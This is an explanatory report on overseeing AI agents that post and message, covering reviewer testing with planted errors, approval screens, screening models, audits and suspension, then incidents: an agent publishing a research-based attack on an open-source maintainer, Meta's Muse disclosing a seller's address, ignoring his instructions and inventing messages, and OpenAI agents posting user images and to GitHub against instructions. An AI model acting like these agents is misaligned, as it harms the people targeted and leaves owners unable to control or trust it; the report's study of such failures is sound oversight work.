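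Passi and Singh similarly argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. A person can only intervene effectively if she understands the agent's limits, can see what it is doing and has some control over it. In the biology laboratory they observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how a group of flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, but that fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the accuracy check. The museum's agent could likewise take the correct opening hours from an old leaflet, and nobody would notice until the hours changed.

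Giving the reviewer a complete record doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about where American presidents were born. The 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read.

The evidence for these arguments is stronger on complacency than on lasting loss of skill. Passi co-wrote both works, and neither measured how reviewers' catch rates changed over months of supervising an agent. Some of the evidence on skill comes from essay writing and from people's own reports of feeling less engaged. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most work in this field relies on artificial checking tasks or on theory.

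Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while a person using an agent is expected to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise actions well. The museum can at least find out how well its own officer does this.

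### Testing the reviewer and making her job easier

An owner can measure a reviewer's attention by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Suppose the museum's software adds one false draft a day to the approval queue, such as a reply with the wrong ticket price. The software records whether the officer rejects the draft, and never publishes it even if she approves it. After 20 days she has caught 16 of the 20, or 80%. With so few tests, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

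The museum can also use the planted errors to estimate how many real errors she missed. If she catches 80% of errors and found eight real ones in the same period, there were probably about ten, and two reached the public. This only works if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Seeing one false draft a day may also make her more alert, so her catch rate might fall if the museum stops planting them.

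Review time is another useful sign. If the officer's average falls from a minute per reply to eight seconds while her approval rate stays the same, she may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are workplace surveillance and that managers could use them to judge staff. They suggest responding to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or more training. A museum with one publicity officer can't rotate reviewers, but it can let the queue wait while she rests.

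Batched review reduces interruptions by letting the officer review a set of related work together after the agent finishes it. She could read ten ticket answers at eleven and ten more at four. She is more likely to notice that two answers give different closing times when she sees them side by side. Batching works better for scheduled posts than for urgent questions, and a batch of 200 would bring back the fatigue that batching is meant to prevent. For a difficult complaint, she could write her own answer before she sees the agent's draft, so that the draft doesn't influence her judgment.

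Reviewers can also make better decisions when they see the steps that led to a proposed action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the final step hides the problem.

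They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen to judge six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
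| The same facts, with the overall effect linked to its evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it around the effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each of these two screens. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and only 20 people used each screen.

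A useful screen for the museum would show the visitor's question, the proposed reply, and a link from each claim to the supporting line on the approved page of facts. It should mark any claim without a source. The links should come from the software's own record of what the agent read, because an agent can give a misleading account of its work. The officer also has to open the links. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

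### Using a second model to screen actions

A second AI model can check an agent's actions before they take effect, as in Claude Code's auto mode. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that auto mode would become the default for three paid plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted use still started in manual.

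Auto mode lets low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead without screening. A second model checks every other action against what the user asked for. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons more carefully before deciding. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

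The main purpose is to stop an agent from doing more than its user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of some code), and the agent also tried to delete shared copies. Another agent tried to put a script on an outside website to get help with an error. The second case is close to posting, because the agent was about to publish something its user might have wanted to keep private.

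In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, down from 8.5% with the fast filter alone. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went too far, though with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

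Anthropic wrote that auto mode was much safer than no checks, but arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic's later test suggests that few people are that careful. According to Hyrax, the screening model caught 89% of the inserted commands that testers mostly missed. An independent test would be more convincing, because Anthropic makes the product and longer unattended sessions make it more useful.

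A screening model's usefulness also depends on what happens after it flags an action. In one of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Hossain and colleagues instead tested a monitor that could block actions itself. It detected 89% of 120 violations, and with one agent it cut the share of runs with a harmful effect from 43% to 5%. A screening model should therefore be able to block the worst actions without asking, and refer only the doubtful ones to a person.

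Suppose the museum had a screening model as accurate as auto mode was on real cases. If 10 of the agent's 1,000 replies were bad, the model would stop about eight and let two through. It would also hold about four good replies by mistake. The officer would read about 12 replies instead of 1,000, and about two-thirds of them would be bad, so she would have good reason to pay attention.

However, those rates come from coding, and a bad reply is a different kind of mistake. Auto mode checks whether the user authorised an action, but an authorised reply can still give the wrong date. The museum's model would need the approved page of facts to check each claim against. It couldn't tell if the page was out of date, and it might miss a joke that offends people in the town for local reasons. The museum would have to measure the model's errors on the museum's old replies before relying on it.

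### Auditing a sample

Routine answers that go out without approval still need some checking afterward. Suppose the officer audits a random 10% of posts and catches 80% of the errors in those she reads. The chance that she catches any particular bad post is:

0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

Let *N* be the average number of bad posts up to and including the first one she catches. The first bad post always counts as one. There is a 92% chance that she misses it, in which case the count effectively starts again:

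*N* = 1 + 0.92 × *N*

*N* = 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5

On average, then, 12.5 bad posts go out up to and including the first one she catches. She has a 43% chance of missing all of the first ten and about a 5% chance of missing all of the first 36.

With 20 posts a day, 1% of them bad, and a minute per check, the officer's choices look like this:

| Share of posts audited | Reading time per day | Average number of bad posts up to the first one caught | Average time until then |
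|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 minutes | 12.5 | 2 months |
| 25% | 5 minutes | 5 | 25 days |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 2.5 | 12.5 days |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 1.25 | 6 days |

These figures are much worse if she isn't paying attention. If she catches only 13.6% of the errors she reads, it would take an average of about 74 bad posts, or a year, for a 10% audit to catch one. The museum should therefore plant errors among the posts she audits as well as among the drafts she approves.

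She can catch more errors without reading more by choosing riskier answers to audit. Suppose half of all errors are in the 10% of answers that respond to an unfamiliar question. If she audits all of those and nothing else, she catches 40% of the errors instead of 8%, and the average falls from 12.5 to 2.5. But she would never see an error in a routine answer, so she should also check a few of those at random.

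Even a complete audit finds a mistake only after the public could have seen it. The museum can then send the visitor a correction and fix the source of the error, but the audit can't protect the first person who reads the reply. Auditing is therefore best for minor mistakes that the museum can correct.

### Delays, limits and automatic suspension

A delay gives the officer a chance to stop a post before anyone reads it. The software holds each finished post for a fixed time, then publishes it unless she cancels. If she checks the queue every two hours and the delay is 30 minutes, she sees a quarter of the posts in time. If she catches 80% of the bad posts she sees, she stops 20% of all bad posts. A two-hour delay would let her see every post and stop 80% of the bad ones, but each visitor would wait two hours for an answer.

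Unlike an approval requirement, a delay lets the post go out if nobody responds. At night, a delay helps only if it lasts until morning. It suits a post about next month's exhibition, which can wait two extra hours, but not a reply to a question about that day's closing time.

Posting limits reduce the damage from errors that nobody has noticed yet, though they don't make errors less likely. The maximum number of bad posts an agent can publish before someone checks is its maximum posting rate multiplied by the time until the check. If an agent gives out a wrong closing date overnight, a limit of five replies an hour instead of 20 would cut the number of people misled from 140 to 35.

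On a busy day, though, a low limit leaves ordinary questions unanswered. The software should put replies over the limit in the officer's queue and alert her, since a sudden rise in volume may be a sign of trouble. She could also set a separate limit of, say, three replies to the same person in an hour. That would end an argument with a visitor before the agent had sent 30 increasingly irritable messages.

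Automatic suspension stops an agent when warning signs accumulate. In auto mode, the software stops the agent and alerts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would need about 5,000 actions to reach 20 blocks by chance. Reaching the limit sooner is a fairly strong sign that something is wrong, although one misunderstanding can cause several false alarms in a row.

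The museum could suspend all posting after two blocked replies in a row, three complaints in an hour, or any serious error the officer finds in an audit. The program that publishes posts should enforce the suspension, so the agent can't lift it. Visitors could get a fixed message saying that staff will answer in the morning.

Suspension only works if something triggers it. A polite reply with the wrong date might pass the screening model and cause no complaint until a family arrives to find the museum closed, so the museum still needs audits. After a suspension, the officer should read the log, correct the replies already sent and find the cause before she restarts the agent. If the agent reads the same page and comments again, it will probably write the same reply.

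## What have agents done when nobody checked their posts and messages?

Audits, delays and suspensions protect the public only if an owner sets them up, and some people have let agents post or send messages that nobody read first. These agents' main failures have been publishing false content, sending messages to people who shouldn't have received them, exceeding the authority their owners gave them, and harming people while pursuing goals their owners set. One incident can involve several of these failures, and approval beforehand would not have prevented all of them.

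### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes how an AI agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked him in February 2026 after he rejected its code.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an agent work from its owner's computer with little supervision. It had its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and its own website with a blog. The website's *About MJ Rathbun* page describes it as "a scientific programmer" with expertise in several languages. Its task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes.

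On matplotlib, the agent picked a small speed improvement that the project had labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the submission was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed it because the project requires a person who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. In his second post, he adds that he had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it, so that a new programmer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to include, whoever wrote it.

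The agent then searched Shambaugh's past work and looked online for personal information about him. It published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. In the post, the agent attributed his decision to insecurity and a fear that AI would replace him, and accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy. Shambaugh reports that the post ignored the context and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". It later published an apology, but the post attacking him stayed online.

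Shambaugh noticed the attack the same day and drafted a public reply within hours. He knew how such agents work and realised that the author was not an angry person who might come after him. But about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. That is his impression, not a survey, but it suggests that a correction doesn't reach everyone who reads the original.

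The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. The site admitted that an AI tool had made them up, and the reporter apologised. A named journalist was responsible for checking the text and didn't, so having a human author doesn't guarantee that anyone has verified AI-generated text.

### How far did a person direct it?

The agent's owner came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the owner's account of the project in his fourth post. The owner called it a social experiment. The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, which kept the owner's personal data safe. It switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The owner had it set its own reminders to check for mentions, submit code and answer comments.

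The owner also had the agent blog frequently about its work so he could read the blog instead of receiving messages. As a result, the public could see each post as soon as the owner could. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". In the five-level scheme, the agent was trying to treat its owner as an approver or consultant, but the owner chose to be an observer.

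The agent's standing instructions, in a SOUL.md file, described it as a "scientific programming God", encouraged strong opinions and advised it not to back down when it was right. They also included a rule not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and its owner doesn't know when the two lines on standing firm and free speech were added. Shambaugh finds the file remarkably tame. It contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safety training.

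Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his odds for each:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | Long research-based posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them, and the agent worked day and night | The only account of the owner's role comes from the owner |
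| The owner directed or approved the attack | 20% | The owner is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time and waited six days to come forward | The owner denies it, and the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
| A person wrote it, or prompted it by hand, while posing as an agent | 5% | People pose as agents elsewhere, and nobody had seen an attack like this before | The account's speed, writing style and hours of activity fit software much better |

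In his third post, Shambaugh uses GitHub's public records to show that the account worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. This makes the third explanation very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between the first two. A person could have sent a five-word instruction in the seventh hour without leaving a trace on GitHub, and the owner described most messages to the agent as about that short.

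Readers questioned early on whether the agent had acted on its own. One commenter on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post that linked to the story, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. A reader of Shambaugh's fourth post thought the attack was too different in tone from the agent's other writing, and suspected that a person was playing a role through the agent.

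The agent's own account doesn't settle the question. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that it was given guidance to stop arguing with maintainers only after the incident. But it also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance, so Shambaugh puts little weight on the comment. The owner's statement is also unclear. The owner denies having ordered the attack and denies having read it, but between those denials the published text reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, but a reader can't be sure.

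The owner's account is most credible where it makes the owner look worse. Somebody who wanted to avoid blame had no reason to invent the instruction to stop asking, or the admission that nobody read the post beforehand. The owner's denial of ordering the attack is weaker evidence, because it helps the owner. Shambaugh's 75% estimate is therefore reasonable, although it is one person's judgment, and he was the person attacked. In any of the likelier explanations, a person gave the agent its accounts, let it publish unread text about named people and kept it running for six more days. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the owner replied only that it "should act more professional".

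Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the next target, since an agent that attacks people without direction and a tool that attacks them on command are both dangerous. But it matters a lot to owners, because if the agent chose the target alone, a well-meaning owner with similar instructions could have the same problem. For example, the museum's agent might respond to a critical review by researching the reviewer.

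### A permission that covered too much

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported Muse's US launch in September. A user can connect it to email, a calendar and other services, and it can act through them while the user is away.

According to SiliconANGLE, Muse's approval system compares each proposed action with the policies the user has already authorised, and asks the user only if none of them covers it. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) states that purchases need approval every time, while users can give standing permission for other tasks. How much else Muse can do without asking therefore depends on how much each standing permission covers.

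Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace sales in late September. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs one sale from his screenshots. Robb had listed a computer keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, and a buyer named Usman arranged to collect it that evening. Usman reached Robb's building at about 9:15, but nobody was there to meet him. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account read "Yep I'm here!" Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

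Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, adds that Usman had brought his wife and daughter and thought throughout that he was talking to Robb. An hour after Usman gave up, he received an apology, also not written by Robb, which claimed that Robb had "got tied up". Robb learned of the offer, the agreed price, the disclosure of his address and the man outside only late that night, when Muse sent him an account of the failed pickup.

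The dispute is over what Robb had permitted. When he connected Muse to Marketplace, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". That let Muse answer all his Marketplace messages from then on, using the information he had supplied, including a pickup address. Robb thought it would still ask before accepting an offer, and he told the Associated Press that he had also expected it to check before sharing the address (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). David Singleton, a Meta executive, responded publicly that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly.

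Both accounts can be true. The software may have found a policy that covered the replies and so never asked for approval, as Meta designed it, while the owner did not realize how much he had consented to. A permission to reply to messages covers both answering "is it still available?" and giving a stranger a home address, though the consequences are very different. Robb says Meta told him it would make the choice clearer.

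When Robb asked Muse for an explanation, it wrote that it had wrongly combined two approvals, one for the pickup location and one for automatic replies, and had "never asked for consent". This is better understood as a plausible explanation that a model generated after the event than as a confession, which is how news reports treated it. It matches what Robb and Meta describe, but only the software's records could show which policy applied.

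Two later failures are harder to explain by a misunderstood button, because Robb had given Muse clear instructions that it didn't follow. He told it to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. By his account, it gave the address to five of them. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes Robb's new rule that Muse should not agree to a pickup without checking with him. That rule, too, was only an instruction to the model, and Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

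### Invented or misdirected messages

The keyboard sale became public because Robb posted about it. Meta's own staff reported other problems with Muse. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Many of the posts came from a group where employees report faults to the team that builds the agent.

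In a November post, an employee said his regular update on weather and tides for fishing had ended with the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances were someone else's. Other employees received messages about childcare they hadn't requested, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. One got a reminder to answer her sister on the encrypted messaging app Signal, which she didn't recall letting Muse read.

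Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026) describes an employee who received an offer to write to a seller about a coffee table. Muse then replied that it had mixed in details of a delivery that didn't appear to be his.

Some of the reported errors cost money. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. According to Infobae, another ended up with premium insurance for his dog at $888 a month instead of $200. These reports seem to conflict with Meta's assurance that every purchase needs approval. The approval step may have failed, the employees may have approved something without understanding it, or they may have used a version with different rules, since Meta says its staff use different versions from the public.

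Meta's spokesman called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, which Meta had already dealt with. In early November, a member of Meta's AI team had explained internally that Muse's instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent things to write about. These tended to involve uncomfortable subjects such as money and safety.

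That explanation is plausible, and it would mean the bank balances were made up rather than leaked, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they were. The recipient couldn't tell a made-up balance from a stranger's real one, so only someone with access to Meta's records could check. It is also unclear whether the fault has been fixed. In late September, a member of the Muse team described a similar report as a temporary glitch that was resolved the same day, but the message about the two bank accounts came weeks later.

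An invented message can still cause harm. If the museum's agent invents a donor's request for a refund and reports it to the publicity officer, she may take real action in response. She would be the last check on the error, but it wouldn't look like one to her because it arrived as news rather than as a draft to approve.

### Thank-you emails from AI Village

In an experiment called AI Village, the non-profit Sage gives several AI agents their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, sets them a shared goal and lets anyone watch. On 25 December 2025 the agents had an unusually open goal, which was to carry out random acts of kindness. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike, a creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Other well-known programmers received similar messages.

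Pike responded with a furious public post. The email was polite, but he hadn't asked for it, and no person had felt the gratitude it expressed. The agents had done roughly what Sage asked, and nobody had told them that strangers might not welcome the result. Sage had reported earlier that the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, most of which contained factual errors or made-up details.

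The organisers responded by changing the agents' prompts to rule out unsolicited email. They said the agents had emailed few people until recently, so the question had hardly come up. The new rule relied on the models to follow it, although the email software could have held every message to a new address.

Even a few unwanted emails take up people's time, because each recipient has to work out whether the message is genuine. An agent can send hundreds with almost no effort from its owner. The museum's agent would cause the same annoyance if it thanked every local business that had ever mentioned the museum.

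### Grok and Tay

Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies publicly when users mention it. In July 2025 the account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". No person approved the replies before they appeared. After users spread screenshots, xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model, which was live for about 16 hours. By its account, the change brought back old instructions to be blunt, to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering and to keep the reply engaging. When users wrote hateful posts, matching their tone produced hateful answers. Another instruction, which xAI had added a few days before, told the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI removed that one during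 the incident, so it is uncertain how much each instruction contributed.

Microsoft's Tay, the chatbot mentioned earlier that ran briefly on Twitter in 2016, had failed in a similar way. Users sent it offensive remarks, and it repeated some and imitated others. Microsoft wrote in its apology that it had built filters and tested the bot with many users but had overlooked this kind of attack. In both cases, the public could influence what the account posted, and the company learned the extent of that influence only after the posts were public.

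Grok had been answering people on X for months. Changes to a few lines of its instructions then made that record useless as a guide to how it would behave.

### What developers and testers found

Some unsanctioned posts came from unreleased agents that companies were developing. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites. The users had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The links were not publicly listed, but anyone with a link could presumably open the image.

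OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September 2026, on a page that tracks its review of its agents' behaviour, and called it an inappropriate use of the data. It removes account details from such images before training, and said it couldn't trace them back to the users. This partly protects users' identities, but it also means that OpenAI can't notify the people concerned. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. The hosting companies have helped OpenAI remove most of the images.

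OpenAI says the uploads happened before it added safeguards in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents also posted information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. That information was already public, so the harm was probably small, but nobody had asked the agents to post it.

OpenAI has separately disclosed that one of its models had the means to post to public GitHub and did so, although its instructions prohibited it. This case is simpler than Robb's, in which the permission was ambiguous.

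The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately looked for such behaviour. In its 122 test runs of July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, or about one for every six runs. The share of runs that went wrong may be lower, since a single run can contain several such actions. The figure is still valuable because the testers also counted the runs in which nothing happened, which news reports don't do.

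### Which incidents would approval have stopped?

The table groups the incidents by their main cause, though some could also fit under another. For example, Grok's replies also contained false claims, but the instructions to be engaging and match the tone explain the replies better.

| What the agent did | Main cause | Would approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published an attack on Shambaugh | Harmful pursuit of a goal | Yes, if the owner had read it and objected |
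| Gave out Robb's address | Exceeded authority | Yes, but "Allow Always" had removed the approval step |
| Wrote to a buyer that Robb was at home | False content | Yes, if Robb himself had been the reviewer |
| Sent Muse users unexplained bank balances | False content, or wrong recipient if they were real | No, because the messages went to the owner |
| Booked a non-refundable stay | Exceeded authority | Yes, if the approval step had worked |
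| Thanked strangers by email | Wrong recipient | Yes |
| Posted hateful replies as Grok or Tay | Harmful pursuit of a goal | In principle, but there were too many replies to read |
| Posted to GitHub against instructions | Exceeded authority | Yes, if the software had enforced it |
| Put 53 users' images online | Wrong recipient | Yes, if the reviewer had seen the images and where they were going |

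Requiring approval could therefore have stopped most of these incidents, if the software enforced it and the reviewer checked carefully. Rathbun's owner might well have approved the attack anyway, since someone who answers "you respond, dont ask me" is unlikely to read its 1,100 words carefully.

The reviewer also needs to know the relevant facts. Nothing in the text "Yep I'm here!" shows that it is false, and only Robb knew he was out.

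A simple filter would catch disclosures better than a reviewer would. The software can compare every outgoing message with a short list of private details, such as home addresses and phone numbers, and hold any message that contains one. This doesn't rely on the model's judgment, and it works even if the owner has allowed all other replies. It would probably have caught the reply to Usman and the five to Robb's friends, unless the agent had described the location in other words.

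An account like Grok's posts too many replies for a person to approve each one, but xAI could have had someone test and approve the change to Grok's instructions.

None of this would have helped the Meta employee who received the bank balances. An owner supervises her agent through the messages it sends her, so she can't approve them first. She can ask for a link to the email or message behind each claim, and distrust any claim without one.

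### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

To estimate how often agents fail, an owner needs the number of failures and the total number of posts and messages. The public cases include only some of the failures and almost no information about the total. Muse has been downloaded more than 10 million times, but an owner can't work out from that how many messages it sent, and about a quarter of the people who set up an account return on a given day.

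The same number of reported bad messages can be consistent with very different error rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the internal posts at Meta describe 25 bad messages from Muse. If 1,000 employees had each received 300 messages, the rate would be one bad message in 12,000. If 10,000 employees had each received 300, it would be one in 120,000. But employees may report only one bad message in ten, which would make the true rate for the smaller group one in 1,200, a hundred times the rate calculated for the larger group.

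Failures are also more likely to be reported when the people involved have an audience or know how agents work. Shambaugh had a blog and understood agents, Pike is famous, and Robb reviews technology for a living. A person with none of these advantages who receives a wrong answer from an agent may never learn that an agent wrote it. Usman thought he was dealing with a rude seller and left Robb a bad rating. He would probably have gone on thinking so if Robb hadn't written to him the next day.

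Coverage of dramatic cases can also make agents seem more dangerous than they are. Newspapers don't cover the thousands of sales that an agent may have arranged without trouble. Several outlets retold the same keyboard sale, so a reader who counts articles instead of incidents will count Robb's case several times.

In tests such as the UK institute's, the testers know the total number of tasks, so they can calculate a failure rate. But that rate covers only the tasks they chose, which may be much harder or more tempting than a museum's correspondence. Neither these tests nor news reports can replace an owner's own checked record, but the incidents make useful test questions. Without publishing the replies, the museum's officer could ask her agent for a curator's home address, or tell it that its last post was worthless and see what it drafts in response.

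## What happens when many agents post to one another?

An owner can't get an error rate from news reports, because nobody counts the ordinary messages. There is a much fuller record of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It looks like Reddit, with threaded comments, votes and thousands of topic communities, but only agents are supposed to post. Researchers downloaded millions of its messages, including ordinary ones. They found little conversation and a lot of spam, and there is good reason to doubt that the agents came up with the site's most famous posts on their own.

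### How an agent joins and posts

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents come to post on Moltbook. Most use OpenClaw, the software that also ran MJ Rathbun. The owner installs a "skill", a text file with instructions for using Moltbook. One instruction is to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, a list of recurring tasks that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. At each check, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. It reads the feed, may write a comment or a post, and stops until the next check. Registration takes a single request to the site, and a person then verifies the agent by email and with a post on X.

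This routine doesn't require the owner to approve posts. She can read her agent's posts on the public site, as anyone can, but she has to go and look. Unless she adds an approval step, she is a level 5 observer.

An owner also hands over some control of her agent's instructions, because Moltbook can change what every agent does by editing one file on its server. If she read and approved the checklist in January, her agent could be following a different one in March.

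### Who was really posting?

Moltbook could not show that a post came from an agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, including the keys of about 1.5 million agents. Only about 17,000 human accounts were behind those agents, or one for every 88 agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Even an owner who carefully checked her agent's log would not have found a post that a stranger made in its name.

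Moltbook went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February with new keys. It also added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through a program.

Zerhoudi and colleagues reach the more reassuring conclusion that there were no bot farms (groups of accounts that one operator runs together), because nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts they linked to agents controlled exactly one agent. But this doesn't show that each agent had a different owner, since one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had the default picture and no biography, and the typical one had no followers.

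### Did the agents hold conversations?

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. When a post received a comment, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds. But in 91.4% of these threads the post's author never commented, and in 85.6% no comment received a reply.

The researchers also measured reciprocity. They counted one link from agent A to agent B if A had written at least one comment to B. Reciprocity is the share of links that have a matching link in the other direction. Of the 1,151,825 links, 37,710 (3.3%) were returned, representing 18,855 pairs of agents that had commented to each other.

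Three studies calculated the same share over shorter periods. Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covered the first three and a half days, *Agents in the Wild* by Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) covered nine days, and Li's study covered fourteen.

| Study | Comments collected | Share of links returned |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz, to 31 January | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, to 5 February | 345,580 | 4.1% |
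| Li, to 10 February | 447,043 | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, to 9 March | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Growth probably explains part of the fall in reciprocity after January. An automated account that comments on thousands of strangers creates thousands of links that nobody returns, and many agents soon stopped posting. Missing comments also lower measured reciprocity, because a returned link counts only if the researcher has both directions. A random sample of half the links would show half the true reciprocity, and Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of comments.

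Zerhoudi and colleagues compare 3.3% reciprocity on Moltbook with 22% on Twitter, but the two figures measure different things. The Twitter figure is the share of connected pairs of users who followed each other, while the Moltbook figure is based on comments. Counted by pairs, Moltbook's figure would be about 1.7%. Reciprocity on Moltbook was clearly low, but the studies don't establish how far below a human forum it was.

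Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether comments engaged with earlier messages, using a language model trained on human debates and social media. The model classified pairs of messages by whether the later one supported, contradicted or rephrased the earlier one, or had no argumentative link to it. It found no link in 64.6% of pairs, support in 34.2% and conflict in 0.01%.

A comment such as "Thanks, that fixed my calendar" can be relevant without supporting or disputing a claim. The conflict figure is so low that the model may fail to detect the ways agents disagree, and the researchers concede that it may misclassify text unlike its training data.

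Copying is easier to measure. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and that seven texts, some of which promoted a cryptocurrency, made up 16.1% of everything posted. The counts don't show whether the duplicates came from one operator's spam or from separate agents that got stuck on the same phrase.

### Did the agents think up the famous posts?

Moltbook became famous because agents appeared to claim consciousness, call for the end of humanity and found a religion about lobsters called Crustafarianism. Li used the timing of these posts to try to work out whether people had prompted them. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, so irregular timing suggests that a person prompted it.

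For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated the gaps between posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. Four gaps of four hours give a score of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a standard deviation of 5.2 hours, which gives a score of 1.3. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. 82% of agents had too few posts to classify. Of the 9,838 that had enough, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

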